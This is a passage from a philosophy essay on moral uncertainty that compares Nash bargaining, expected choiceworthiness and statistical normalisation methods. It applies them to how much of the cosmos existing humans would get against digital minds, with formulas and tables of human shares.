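
For someone in that position, a fallback of zero or a weighted lottery seems most defensible. Both depend only on the views and the credences in them, and they give nearly the same share.

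### Can an unlikely view win everything?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt find the Nash approach more resistant to fanaticism than maximising expected choiceworthiness, though not immune. They imagine Heiyau, who is almost sure that insects are not sentient, but devotes nearly all her time and money to them because about 10¹⁹ are alive at any time. Someone who strongly doubts that digital minds matter could likewise end up giving them nearly everything because there are so many of them. Under Nash's formula, large numbers alone don't give an unlikely view more influence, because multiplying all its scores by a constant doesn't change the outcome.

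It can still win through the fallback. Take two basic options, one favoured by an unlikely view and one by a likely view. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the unlikely view gets its favourite for certain if the odds in its favour exceed the product of two ratios:

- the likely view's loss from getting the unlikely view's favourite instead of its own, divided by its gain from that option over the fallback;
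- the unlikely view's gain from its favourite over the fallback, divided by its gain from its favourite over the likely view's favourite.

The condition holds most easily when the fallback is very bad on the likely view and not much worse than the available options on the unlikely one. Suppose a person has 1% credence in a linear human-centred view and 99% in an impartial view, so the odds are 1 to 99, and the fallback scores zero on the human-centred view. Humans then get everything if the fallback scores below −99 on the impartial view. A cosmos of suffering digital minds might well be that bad. The impartial representative would then accept almost anything to avoid it, so humans would get everything despite the person's 99% credence in the impartial view.

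Satiation largely removes this danger. With the same credences, a fallback of −99 and k = 1/90,000, the human share rises from 0.033% to 0.33%. Only an even worse fallback would raise it much further, because the human-centred side gains so little from additional galaxies.

Under Nash bargaining, an unlikely impartial view does almost as well as it could in the moral parliament. If that view has one-in-a-million credence and the fallback is zero, the formula gives digital minds 7.7% of the cosmos. In any case, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt are unsure that fanaticism is always a mistake.

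### A sure split or an equivalent gamble

Maximising Nash's product is the same as maximising the sum of the logarithms of the gains, weighted by credence. Logarithms rise ever more slowly, so a loss on one view matters more than an equal gain on another. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call this moral risk aversion. If two views have equal credence, an act that scores 2 on one and 1 on the other has the same expected choiceworthiness as an act with an expected score of 1.5 on both. With a fallback of zero, the second act ranks higher under Nash's formula, because the square root of 1.5 × 1.5 is 1.5, while the square root of 2 × 1 is about 1.41.

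This seems to explain why many people want to divide a donation between two causes even when each view is linear. But the formula depends only on the expected score on each view, so, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt point out, it gives the same rating to dividing the money as to tossing a suitably weighted coin for all of it. They doubt that people who want to split would be just as happy with the coin. If they are right, either the views in such cases aren't linear, or the intuition that splitting is better than choosing one cause is wrong.

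A defender could reply that if many donors each tossed a coin, their total giving would still be divided. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reject this because it uses a theory of moral uncertainty to solve a coordination problem. The reply helps even less with the cosmos, because a single toss would allocate all of its resources.

The objection is strong if both views are linear, because the formula then gives the same score to guaranteeing humans half of the cosmos and to risking their extinction on a coin toss. It is much weaker if the human-centred view satiates. The guaranteed human share of 0.33% then scores 0.997 on both views, while the coin toss scores only about 0.5. No other gamble between splits can match the guaranteed share on both views.

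The formula is neutral about risks that both sides share. A gamble with a 10% chance of losing the whole cosmos, and the 0.33% split otherwise, has an expected score of about 0.9 on each view. The formula ranks it equal to a guaranteed arrangement with the same scores. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against the formula, because such a gamble isn't safe on any view. But the scores already include each view's attitude to gambling, so adherents of both views would rank the two options equally. Anyone who still prefers the guarantee needs a reason for caution that neither view provides.

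Moral risk aversion also has the odd consequence that the formula can rank a coin toss above both of its possible results. In the linear case with equal credence in the two views, giving everything to humans and giving everything to digital minds each have a product of zero, because each is worthless on one view. A coin toss between them has a positive product. Someone who applied the formula again after the coin landed would therefore want another toss. This breaks the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which a lottery between two equally good options cannot be better than either.

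Hänni and Popper treat the violation as a sign of irrationality, relying on a theorem by the economist John Harsanyi. If every moral view and the decision-maker follow expected utility theory, and the decision-maker never goes against a preference that all the views share, she must maximise a weighted sum of their scores, with the same weights every time. Nash's formula does not keep the weights fixed. In their example, the fallback is always zero and two views have equal credence. When each view's favourite option scores 1 on that view and 0 on the other, the formula gives the views equal weight. When the first view's favourite scores 2 on that view instead, the second view gets twice as much weight as the first.

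This is more of a problem for someone who wants a consistent policy over many decisions than for a division that happens only once. Passing the test is also weak evidence in a method's favour, because My Favourite Theory passes it by giving one view all the weight, which could leave humans with nothing. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt acknowledge the violation but do not treat it as an objection in itself, since any real alternative to maximising expected choiceworthiness must break some axiom of expected utility theory.

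### Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's verdict

In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively judged the bargaining approach inferior to at least one version of maximising expected choiceworthiness, the one that equalises some measure of the spread of each view's scores. They thought the two methods could deal with irrelevant options like the rat experiment equally well. The bargaining approach resists fanaticism somewhat better, which they called the most plausible reason to disagree with their verdict. They objected to its form of moral risk aversion and to the fact that its advice can change when a person settles several decisions together instead of separately. The abstract of their 2023 working paper still favoured maximising expected choiceworthiness.

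The version published in the *Journal of Moral Philosophy* in 2024 is more even-handed, and its abstract leaves open which approach is superior. In a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, the paper describes the bargaining approach as neither obviously superior nor "clearly inferior". For the human share in the two-view model, the choice between approaches may matter less than the choice of fallback, since equalising the range of the two views' scores also gives humans about 0.33% at equal credence.

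## What happens to the human share if both views are measured in the same units of value?

If a person can measure both moral views in the same units, she can average them as she would the possible results of a gamble. The most natural way of matching the units then gives digital minds everything unless she is almost certain of the human-centred view. Anyone who rejects this result has to dispute either the matching or the averaging.

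### Averaging the views

Under the rule of maximising expected choiceworthiness, a person multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each view by her credence in that view, adds up the results and picks the option with the highest total. Susan, the doctor, has equal credence in both views. Giving the whole vial to either Anne, the human, or Charlotte, the chimpanzee, has an expected choiceworthiness of 50, while splitting it has 73.5, so Susan should split it.

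MacAskill and colleagues defend the rule by arguing that people should treat moral doubts like factual ones. In their example, Sophie is sure that it is wrong to eat a person but unsure whether chickens are persons. She can't tell whether her doubt is about what chickens experience or about which traits make something a person. MacAskill and colleagues think it would be bizarre if the two doubts called for different rules, because Sophie might then need to find out which one she had before ordering dinner. The same argument applies to the earlier doubts about a program's pain.

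Averaging the two views' scores only makes sense if the scores share a unit. The figures for Susan assume that a point of welfare for Anne matters equally on both views. If everything mattered 25 times as much on the view that counts chimpanzees, giving the whole vial to Charlotte would narrowly beat the split. Neither view's ranking of options and gambles determines that multiplier, so Susan needs a way to compare value across the two views (an intertheoretic comparison).

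### Matching the views on benefits to existing people

The natural way to compare the two views is to assume that they give the same value to a benefit to a living human, since both count such benefits. The impartial view then adds the value of new minds, which the human-centred view leaves out.

MacAskill and colleagues apply this reasoning to two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures. In their example, a world with 100 humans has a value of 100 on both views. Adding 800 animals, each worth half as much as a human, leaves that value at 100 on the first view and raises it to 500 on the second, so more is at stake on the second view. That seems right, because a person who came to believe that animals matter would also think the world contained more value than she had realised.

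In *Moral Uncertainty About Population Axiology*, Greaves and Ord (2017) work out what this implies for large populations. They compare the Total View, total utilitarianism's ranking of outcomes, with a person-affecting view that counts only people who already exist or who will exist whatever is chosen. Suppose the present generation could give up 0.1% of its lifetime well-being to lower the risk of imminent extinction by one in 100,000. If humanity would otherwise last another million years, with 7 billion new people per century, the sacrifice prevents an expected loss of 700 million lives, while the well-being given up is equivalent to 7 million lives. The sacrifice is 99 times as good on the Total View as it is bad on the person-affecting view, so anyone with more than 1% credence in the Total View should make it.

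The stakes are more lopsided for space settlement. Greaves and Ord imagine settling 100,000 planets in the Milky Way for 200,000 years each. Each planet has a tenth of Earth's population, with half the quality of life. To start the process, people on Earth accept a 10% lower quality of life for a century. The gain on the Total View is 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view. With only ten settlements lasting 1,000 years each, the gain would still be about 49 times the loss.

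As the number of possible future people grows, the stakes on the Total View grow without limit, while the objections from the rival views that Greaves and Ord consider never exceed a fixed strength. With enough people, the Total View's verdict therefore wins at any credence above zero. Greaves and Ord call this effect overpowering.

They add a qualification about critical-level views, on which a new life makes the world better only if its well-being exceeds some threshold. These views have stakes as large as the Total View's, and averaging merges them with it. For example, 40% credence in the Total View and 10% in a view with a given threshold have the same effect as 50% credence in a view with a fifth of that threshold. If mass-produced digital minds had lives barely worth living, their well-being might fall below the merged threshold, and the dominant verdict would then be against creating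 them.

### The human share at different stakes

In the illustrative two-view model, let R be the stakes on the impartial view divided by the stakes on the human-centred view. The stakes are the difference in value between the best and worst splits. If p is the credence in the human-centred view, the expected choiceworthiness of a human share h is

p × h/(h + k) + (1 − p) × R × (1 − h).

This is highest when a slightly larger human share would add as much to the first term as it took from the second. The solution is

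h = √(pk/((1 − p)R)) − k,

or zero if that number is negative. At equal credence it simplifies to √(k/R) − k. The table again uses k = 1/90,000. Its last column covers the linear human-centred view, on which humans get nothing below the credence shown and everything above it.

| Stakes ratio R | Human share at equal credence | Credence above which humans get anything | Credence above which humans get everything, if their view is linear |
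|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.33% | 0.0011% | 50% |
| 100 | 0.032% | 0.11% | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.009% | 1.1% | 99.9% |
| 10,000 | 0.002% | 10% | 99.99% |
| 90,000 | 0 | 50% | 99.999% |
| 1 million | 0 | 91.7% | 99.9999% |
| 1 billion | 0 | 99.99% | 99.9999999% |

When the stakes are equal, humans get 0.33%, as they do under Nash bargaining with a fallback of zero. At R = 1,000 they get about 1.9 million galaxies, close to the 2 million in Shulman and Bostrom's policy C. Their share reaches zero at R = 90,000.

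If the human-centred view is linear, each additional galaxy given to humans adds a constant amount of value on that view and subtracts a constant amount on the other. So if the first galaxy is worth giving to humans, the last one is too. A person with equal credence in the two views should give humans everything if R is 0.99 and nothing if R is 1.01. Nash bargaining would give humans half in both cases.

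### How large is the ratio?

The natural way to compare the two views is to tie R to how efficiently digital minds produce well-being. Suppose the human-centred score tracks human well-being, and digital minds produce E times as much well-being per unit of resources as humans do with the first resources they receive. Near a human share of zero, the human-centred score rises by 1/k per unit of resources, so R must equal E/k. Substituting E/k for R in the formula shows that humans get resources only if the odds on the human-centred view, p/(1 − p), are greater than E.

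The constant k has dropped out, so the result is the same whether humans need 2 million galaxies or one solar system. At equal credence, humans get nothing once digital minds are as efficient as they are, and super-beneficiaries are by definition far more efficient. In Shulman and Bostrom's energy example, digital minds are 120 times as efficient, which makes R 10.8 million. Humans then get nothing unless credence in the human-centred view exceeds 99.2%. If R is one billion, digital minds are about 11,000 times as efficient as humans.

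Adding human well-being to the impartial score helps humans only a little. With equal credence in both views, humans would get nothing once digital minds were twice as efficient as humans. If digital minds were 120 times as efficient, humans would still need about 99.2% credence in the view that favors them to get a share.

The ratio would be lower if benefits to humans mattered more on the human-centred view than on the impartial one. Tarsney discusses a similar ambiguity in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, using the example of Simone, who is unsure whether everyone's well-being counts equally or whether people below some threshold count double relative to everyone else. The second theory could give extra weight to the badly off or reduced weight to the well off. Tarsney thinks the theory's explanation for the difference usually settles which. For example, if deprivation is a separate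 evil on top of the unhappiness it causes, the badly off get extra weight.

The same question arises for the human-centred view. Someone who holds it because she thinks there is no reason to create happy beings is dropping part of the impartial view, so the natural comparison fits. Someone who favours humans as a parent favours a child presumably thinks that benefits to humans matter more than they would impartially. But if digital minds are 120 times as efficient, human well-being must count for about 120 times as much on the human-centred view before humans get anything at equal credence. For them to get 0.01%, it must count for about 12,000 times as much, which is more than most parents would claim for their child's welfare over a stranger's.

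A person could also be unsure about the ratio itself, and her average then depends on which view's unit she holds fixed. Suppose she thinks R is equally likely to be one or one billion. If she holds the human-centred unit fixed, the average R is about 500 million, and humans get nothing at equal credence. If she holds the impartial unit fixed, the human-centred stakes are equally likely to be one or one billionth, so they average about a half. That amounts to an R of about 2, and humans get 0.23%. MacAskill and colleagues believe that moral theories come in versions with different absolute stakes, so on their account there is a fact about which unit varies, though a person would still need to know it.

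### Do such comparisons exist?

Some philosophers think the question has no answer. MacAskill and colleagues say that Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman hold that theories are never comparable, and that John Broome holds that they almost never are. The general argument is that a view's scores represent only its ranking of options and gambles. Multiplying all the scores by a thousand leaves that ranking unchanged, so asking whether a point on one view is worth more than a point on another is meaningless.

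Brian Hedden adds that natural-looking comparisons lead to absurd results. In the earlier example of quadrupling the population while halving average happiness, someone who measured the total and average views in the same units of value would have to choose the larger population unless she was more than 99.9999999916% confident in the average view.

Tarsney replies with an easier case. Clara is certain that pleasure is good but unsure whether beauty is good too. Her two theories agree completely about pleasure, so she can measure value in units of pleasure under both. If she has 30% credence that beauty matters, she should give it 30% of the weight it would have if she were sure. Tarsney concedes that very different theories, such as utilitarianism and an absolute ban on killing, may be impossible to compare, but he thinks this is no reason to refuse to compare theories that share enough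 content. An investor who believes that duties to country and family are incomparable can still compare the expected returns on two stocks.

MacAskill and colleagues also point to ordinary speech. People understand the claim that killing animals is much worse if they have rights like ours than if they don't, and this claim compares the stakes on two moral views.

The sceptics are right that some pairs of theories have no obvious exchange rate, but the conflict over digital minds includes some of the pairs that are easiest to compare. Utilitarianism for all minds and utilitarianism for existing humans differ only in who counts. A human-centred view based on property rights or on humanity's claim to a home is much harder to compare with utilitarianism.

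Scepticism does not guarantee humans a share either. Tarsney tentatively suggests that a person might compare views within groups of similar theories, then act on her best guess about which group is right. If the rights-based and impartial views belong to different groups, a small change in credence could again reduce the human share from everything to nothing.

### Bounded views against linear ones

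Satiation raises another problem for comparing views, which Forethought examines in *No Easy Eutopia*. The essay considers three utilitarian views with equal credence. The first sets no limit on value, the second limits only how good the future can be, and the third limits both how good and how bad it can be. If extinction scores 0 and the best feasible future scores 1 on all three views, a common-sense utopia confined to the solar system scores 0.0001 on the first and 0.8 on each of the others, for an average of 0.533.

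Forethought calls this choice of scale arbitrary and gives a reason to reject it. In the 1920s, astronomers began to realise that the reachable universe is over a billion times larger than they had thought. If the best feasible future always scores 1, anyone who heard this would have had to give the unlimited view less than a billionth of its previous weight when choosing between options of a known size. It would be absurd for a view to become irrelevant because there turned out to be more of what it values.

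The alternative is to match the views in pairs. The first two seem to agree on how bad bad things are, and the last two seem to agree on the value of reaching the upper limit. Linking these judgements gives a common scale, on which the stakes are highest under the unlimited view and lowest under the view with both limits.

The choice of scale can reverse practical advice. Forethought compares a cautious plan with an ambitious one. The cautious plan has a 90% chance of the common-sense utopia, a 5% chance of the best future and a 5% chance of extinction. The ambitious plan has a 70% chance of the best future, a 20% chance of extinction and a 10% chance of a dystopia. If extinction is set at 0 and the best future at 1, the cautious plan is far better and the ambitious one is worse than extinction. Under the pairwise comparison, the ambitious plan is far better.

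Forethought draws no strong conclusion, but thinks that unlimited views should usually weigh more heavily when every option is better than extinction. In the two-view model, that means R is above 1 when the human-centred view satiates. The essay also mentions a counterargument. Before knowing what the world was like, a supporter of an unlimited view would want most of her influence in worlds where vastly more value was possible, perhaps infinitely more, so she would accept very little influence in this one. If R were therefore 0.001, humans would get 10.5% of the cosmos at equal credence, or 2.1 billion galaxies.

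### Fanaticism or a proper response to stakes?

The usual objection to maximising expected choiceworthiness is that it leads to fanaticism, where a view with tiny credence determines the choice because the stakes are enormous if that view is true. MacAskill and colleagues describe Doug, who could save ten lives by telling a lie. He has 99% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in a theory on which lying is infinitely wrong. Maximising expected choiceworthiness would rule out the lie, even if his credence in that theory were one in a trillion.

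MacAskill and colleagues reply that factual uncertainty raises the same problem, since nobody can rule out an infinitely good heaven that only churchgoers enter. Any solution for factual uncertainty should also work for uncertainty about moral views. They admit that nobody has found a fully satisfactory solution.

Greaves and Ord point out that one view can overpower others even with finite stakes, as in the cosmos, if the numbers are large enough, and that such numbers are realistic in population ethics. They think following the overpowering view is more like sensibly insuring a house against an unlikely disaster than like handing a wallet to a mugger who promises astronomical rewards by magic. They give two reasons. First, nobody should have much less than 1% credence in the Total View and its relatives, given how well they have held up in debate. Second, the verdicts Greaves and Ord consider,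 such as paying to reduce extinction risk, override only mild preferences.

Dividing the cosmos meets the first condition but not the second. At equal credence, neither view is improbable, so the fanaticism objection doesn't apply. But the rule still gives humans nothing, not even the resources they need to stay alive, and most people would find that abhorrent. Greaves and Ord recommend that any repair to the rule affect only extreme cases of low probability and high stakes. Such a repair might protect humans from a view with one-in-10,000 credence, but not from one with 50% credence. Greaves and Ord don't think it unreasonable to reject the whole approach because of overpowering, though they note that the alternatives also have serious problems.

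Shulman and Bostrom cite Greaves and Ord on this point but offer no argument for their opinion that setting something aside for existing humans is more plausible. That opinion is hard to reconcile with the natural comparison, given their own figures. At equal credence, the rule recommends a 0.01% human share only if R is 900. With k at 1/90,000, digital minds would then be a hundredth as efficient as humans at turning resources into well-being, whereas Shulman and Bostrom expect them to be far more efficient.

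## How does normalising the views by range or variance change the human share?

Measuring both views in the same units of well-being leaves humans with nothing at equal credence. Statistical normalisation instead sets the exchange rate by rescaling each view's scores so that some measure of their spread is the same for every view. The person then maximises expected choiceworthiness as before. In the two-view model at equal credence, equalising the range of the scores gives humans 0.33% of all resources. Equalising the variance gives them between about 0.2% and 3.1%, depending on how much weight each possible split gets in the calculation.

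In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) judge such methods by the principle of equal say, which holds that views with equal credence should have equal influence over a person's decisions. If a person assumes average and total utilitarianism agree about worlds with one inhabitant, total utilitarianism will decide almost every real choice, even if she thinks it much less likely to be true. If she instead assumes they agree about worlds with 10¹⁰⁰ inhabitants, average utilitarianism will decide almost every real choice. Equal say requires an exchange rate in between.

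### Equal ranges

Range normalisation makes the gap between each view's best and worst options the same size. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed it for moral theories and compared it to counting every ballot equally however strongly each voter feels. Economists know it as the zero-one rule, a way of comparing different people's preferences.

To normalise, a person divides each view's scores by their spread. The stakes ratio R, which multiplies the impartial scores in the formula for expected choiceworthiness, then becomes

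R = spread of the human-centred scores ÷ spread of the impartial scores.

The smaller a view's original spread, the more this magnifies its scores. At equal credence, the best human share is still √(k/R) − k. The human-centred scores run from 0 to 1/(1 + k) and the impartial ones from 0 to 1, so R is 0.99999. With k at 1/90,000, the human share is

1/300 − 1/90,000 = 0.33%, or 66 million galaxies.

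Nash bargaining with a fallback of zero gives the same figure. It maximises the sum of the logarithms of the scores, while range normalisation maximises the sum of the scores. This makes hardly any difference here, because both views score about 0.997 at the chosen split, and the logarithm of a number that close to 1 is almost equal to the number minus 1. At equal credence the two methods agree exactly, because the two views' options are mirror images in this model. At 10% or 90% credence they agree to within 1% of the share.

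Range normalisation and Nash's formula give different results when one view is very unlikely. With one-in-a-million credence in the impartial view, Nash's formula gives digital minds 7.7% of the cosmos, while range normalisation gives them nothing. This is because even the last galaxies add value on the human-centred view at a rate of about 1/90,000, which is greater than the one-in-a-million credence in the impartial view.

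If the human-centred view is linear, the scores h and 1 − h have the same spread, so R is 1 under both range and variance normalisation. The view with more credence then gets everything.

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject range normalisation because of cases like Sophie's. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory that forbids all lying and 99% in a form of utilitarianism on which nothing can be better than ten billion happy lives or worse than ten billion lives of agony. A murderer comes to her door, and she could save her family by lying. The absolutist theory classes almost every act as either permissible or terrible, so an ordinary lie is close to its worst option. Range normalisation therefore makes the lie as bad on that theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the other. Sophie must not lie, and this would still be true if her credence in absolutism were one in a hundred million.

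Range normalisation scales each view by the gap between its best and worst options, ignoring where the others lie. This may count against humans when dividing the cosmos. On a satiating human-centred view, a few splits are terrible and nearly all the rest are almost equally good. The terrible splits stretch the scale, so differences among the rest count for little.

### Equal variance

Variance is the average squared distance of the scores from their mean, and its square root is the standard deviation. Variance normalisation divides each view's scores by their standard deviation, so every option affects the scale. The result depends on which options are included and how much weight each has.

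Suppose first that every human share from 0 to 1 has equal weight. The impartial scores are then spread evenly from 0 to 1, which gives a variance of 1/12 and a standard deviation of 0.289. For the human-centred view, it is easier to work with the shortfall from a perfect score, k/(h + k), which has the same variance as the score itself:

- The average shortfall is k × ln((1 + k)/k) = 0.000127.
- The average squared shortfall is k/(1 + k) = 0.0000111.
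- The variance is 0.0000111 − 0.000127², which is still about 0.0000111, so the standard deviation is 0.00333.

R is therefore 0.00333/0.289 = 0.0115, and the human share is √(k/0.0115) − k = 3.1%, or about 620 million galaxies.

Humans get nine times as much under variance normalisation as under range normalisation because most splits score almost the same on the human-centred view. Human shares above 1% make up 99% of the options, and they all score between 0.9989 and 1. The standard deviation is therefore tiny, and dividing by it magnifies the few large differences, which occur where the human share is near zero. One point on the human-centred view then counts as much as 87 points on the impartial view. Nash's formula would give the human-centred view that much weight only if humans were already almost 99% satisfied without a deal.

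Under variance normalisation, the human share also depends less on how much humans need. It is roughly proportional to the fourth root of k, rather than the square root as under range normalisation. If the Milky Way alone would score 0.9 on the human-centred view, humans get about 47,000 galaxies under range normalisation and over 16 million under variance normalisation.

Most of the extra share disappears if the views are normalised over only Shulman and Bostrom's three policies. Policy A gives humans everything, B gives them nothing and C gives them 0.01%. These policies score 0.99999, 0 and 0.9 on the human-centred view, and 0, 1 and 0.9999 on the impartial view. With equal weight on each policy, the standard deviations are 0.450 and 0.471, so the exchange rate R is 0.954. Using that rate to choose among all possible splits would give humans 0.34%.

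A third approach gives equal weight to each tenfold increase in the human share. Suppose the options run from one hundred-millionth of the cosmos (200 galaxies) to all of it, spaced evenly on a logarithmic scale. This scale has length ln(10⁸) ≈ 18.42.

- For the impartial view, the average of h is 1/18.42 = 0.0543 and the average of h² is half that, or 0.0271. The variance is 0.0271 − 0.0543² = 0.0242, and the standard deviation is 0.156.
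- For the human-centred view, the average score is ln((1 + k)/(10⁻⁸ + k))/18.42 = 11.407/18.42 = 0.619. The average squared score is (11.407 − 0.999)/18.42 = 0.565. The variance is 0.565 − 0.619² = 0.182, and the standard deviation is 0.426.

R is now 0.426/0.156 = 2.74, and the human share is 0.20%, or 40 million galaxies. Starting the scale at a single galaxy would lower the share only slightly, to 0.18%. The impartial view gains influence because most of these splits barely lower its score, so its scores vary less than the human-centred ones.

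### Other measures of spread

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also consider two measures based on average differences. The mean absolute difference is the average gap between two options, and the mean absolute deviation around the median is the average gap between an option and the middle-ranked one. They discuss two further methods that critics had raised to show how arbitrary range normalisation was. Andrew Sepielli asked why one should not equalise the gap between the best option and the mean, and the economist Amartya Sen pointed out that a rule equivalent to equalising the gap between the mean and the worst option would be just as symmetrical. The table gives the human share at equal credence under all six methods.

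| Measure that is equal for both views | Human share, all splits weighted evenly | Human share, splits weighted evenly on a logarithmic scale |
|---|---|---|
| Range | 0.33% | 0.33% |
| Variance | 3.1% | 0.20% |
| Mean absolute difference | 13% | 0.15% |
| Mean absolute deviation around the median | 16% | 0.13% |
| Best option minus mean | 22% | 0.12% |
| Mean minus worst option | 0.23% | 0.41% |

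Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reject the last two methods because they treat mirror-image views differently. Suppose one view rates most options as good and a few as terrible, and another view is the exact reverse. To give them equal say, a method should scale both by the same amount. But equalising the gap from best to mean favours the first view, and equalising the gap from mean to worst favours the second. When all splits have equal weight, the human-centred view is of the first kind, so these two methods give human shares as far apart as 22% and 0.23%.

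Variance and the two average-difference measures pass this test, and they also give the absolutist theory less influence than range normalisation does. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues have no clear intuition about which of the three handles their cases best. The choice could matter a great deal when dividing the cosmos, since the human share ranges from 3% to 16% across the three measures if splits are weighted evenly. On the logarithmic scale, all three give humans between 0.13% and 0.20%, so the weighting of splits affects the human share more than the choice of measure does.

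### Which options count, and for how much?

Simply counting options doesn't avoid the question of how to weight them. MacAskill and colleagues give an example with four options and two theories, each with a variance of 54. If the fourth option comes in two morally identical versions and is counted twice, the variances become 59.2 and 66.2. Normalising again would reduce the second theory's influence for no good reason. They solve this by giving each option a weight and dividing that weight between its versions, which keeps both variances at 54.

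Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest taking the weights from the person's fundamental prior, the credences she would have before seeing any evidence. If she used her current credences, the exchange rate between moral views would shift whenever she learned something about the world. But they admit that if priors only have to be consistent, her prior is just a psychological fact about her. The human share would then depend on which splits she found likely before she knew anything about them.

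The logarithmic weighting seems more reasonable than the even one. Even weighting gives the step from 51% to 52% as much significance as the step from nothing to 1%, and it puts 99% of the weight on shares above 1%. The shares that people have seriously considered range from one galaxy in 20 billion to half of the cosmos, and differ mainly in their order of magnitude. This makes 0.2% easier to defend than 3.1%, but the reason concerns the options rather than the principle of giving each view an equal say.

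### Two arguments for variance

Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also offer two formal arguments, each with a precise definition of equal say. The first measures a view's say by its distance from indifference, because a view that is indifferent between all options never affects a decision and so has no say. With two options, a view's scores are the coordinates of a point on a graph, and the indifferent views form a diagonal line. If a view scores the options 4 and 1, the nearest indifferent view scores both at 2.5. For any finite number of options, the distance between a view and the nearest indifferent view is proportional to the standard deviation of the view's scores. Placing all views at the same distance from indifference therefore gives them the same variance.

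This argument depends on measuring distance in a straight line. Adding up the separate gaps instead leads to normalising by the mean absolute deviation around the median, and counting only the largest gap leads to normalising by range. Straight-line distance is the only one of the three that treats all directions alike, but Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that this is not decisive.

Their second argument uses the idea of voting power, the chance that one vote changes an election's result. Suppose a person knows nothing about how her credence will be divided, and then adds a tiny amount of credence to one view. If equal say means that this has the same chance of changing her decision whichever view she picks, she should equalise the mean absolute difference. But some changes matter more than others, so equal say could instead mean that the extra credence improves her decision by the same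 expected amount, as judged by the view that receives it. In that case, she should equalise the variance. Variance is the only method that both arguments support. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also think it comes from the most natural version of each, so they conclude that it is the best of these methods.

However, the arguments don't settle the human share, because both still need weights for the options. It is much easier to treat options symmetrically when they form a short list than when they vary continuously. By this definition, the impartial and human-centred views would get an equal say at a human share of 3.1% and also at 0.2%.

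*Intertheoretic utility comparison*, a blog post by someone who worked on the problem with Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord, is less optimistic. It reports that their search for a principled way to normalise each view separately failed "in a certain sense". It also notes that adding an irrelevant option can change the verdict of any normalisation that respects unanimous preferences and doesn't let one view dictate. For example, adding a cosmos full of suffering digital minds as an option doubles the range of the impartial scores, so range normalisation raises the human share to 0.47%, just as Nash's formula does when that option is the fallback. Variance normalisation has the same weakness, and *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* includes a troubling example involving trained AI agents.

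### One decision or every decision?

So far, we have measured the spread over the options in one decision, the division of the cosmos. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call this narrow normalisation. Broad normalisation equalises the expected spread over all the decisions a person might face, weighting each decision by its prior probability.

Narrow normalisation works badly when there are only two options. The better option on each view gets the top score and the other gets the bottom score, so the view with more credence wins, however little it has to gain. Suppose a person has 51% credence in the impartial view and chooses between policies A, B and C. With equal ranges, C, which gives humans 0.01%, wins with a score of 0.95, against 0.51 for B and 0.49 for A. If A becomes unavailable, B beats C by 0.51 to 0.49, and humans get nothing. They lose their share because an option she would not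 have chosen was removed. On the views' original scales, the switch from C to B gains only 0.0001 on the impartial view and loses 0.9 on the human-centred view.

Narrow methods can also lead to cycles. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prove this with three theories and three options, using the fact that every narrow method reduces to a majority vote when there are two options. The three views that produced a cycle in the moral parliament therefore produce one under narrow methods too.

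Gustafsson's objection to My Favourite Theory also applies to narrow normalisation. Imagine a person with equal credence in two theories who is about to read an argument that will raise her credence in one of them to 60%. Whichever theory the argument favours, she will then choose between two options, the first scoring 5 on the favoured theory and 1 on the other, and the second scoring 4 on both. Normalising within that choice makes the gain of 1 on the favoured theory count as much as the loss of 3 on the other, so her higher credence in the favoured theory leads her to take the first option. Before reading the argument, she can work out that this policy has an expected score of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on each theory, whereas always taking the second option would guarantee 4.

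She could avoid this by normalising over every plan available at the start. But then her later choices would depend on options she no longer had, which Gustafsson finds implausible. He concludes that every approach that doesn't compare stakes across theories has one problem or the other.

MacAskill and Ord have defended both broad and narrow normalisation. In a paper with Cotton-Barratt, they prefer broad normalisation, partly because of the cycles and, more importantly, because only broad methods allow the same decision, such as whether to lie, to be high-stakes for a Kantian and low-stakes for a utilitarian. In a book with Bykvist published the same year, they tentatively prefer narrow normalisation, partly because people can use it. Broad normalisation requires comparing an option with every option a person could ever face, and nobody knows how to do that. In the paper, they respond that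 they aim to say which choice is correct and leave practical decision procedures for later.

MacAskill and colleagues also play down the danger of cycles in the book, citing Arif Ahmed's argument that people with cyclical preferences need not accept a series of trades that leaves them worse off. Gustafsson replies that even a little planning ahead defeats Ahmed's solution.

### How a broad method can shrink the human share

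Under a broad method, a view's influence over the division of the cosmos depends on how much is at stake on that view in all other decisions. Suppose one decision in 10,000 concerns the division of the cosmos and the rest are ordinary choices about the lives of existing people. On the human-centred view, the values of the options in an ordinary choice have a standard deviation of 0.01. On the impartial view, those options hardly differ in value compared with the options for dividing the cosmos.

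With evenly weighted splits, the expected variances are as follows:

- For the impartial view, it is 1/12 × 1/10,000 = 0.00000833, so the standard deviation is 0.00289. All of this comes from the cosmic decision.
- For the human-centred view, it is almost exactly 0.01² = 0.0001, so the standard deviation is 0.01. Nearly all of this comes from ordinary decisions.

R is therefore 0.01/0.00289 = 3.46, and humans get 0.18% instead of 3.1%. The share keeps falling as cosmic decisions become rarer.

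| How often a decision concerns the cosmos | R | Human share |
|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.0115 | 3.1% |
| 1 in 100 | 0.345 | 0.57% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.46 | 0.18% |
| 1 in a million | 34.6 | 0.056% |

The human-centred view uses up most of its influence on ordinary choices, where it faces little opposition, and has less left for the choice about dividing the cosmos. This resembles the deals over time in Lloyd's property rights approach. Humans lose little in this example, since a share of 0.056% still scores 0.98 on the human-centred view. But the result depends on a guess about how often to expect a choice about dividing the universe, and people have little experience on which to base that estimate.

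### If there is no limit to how good things can be

On many moral views, things can always get better. According to total utilitarianism, for example, adding another happy person is always an improvement. If the options include every conceivable world, such a view has no best option, so it has no range to equalise. Narrow normalisation avoids this problem in the two-view model because the cosmos is finite and the impartial score cannot exceed 1.

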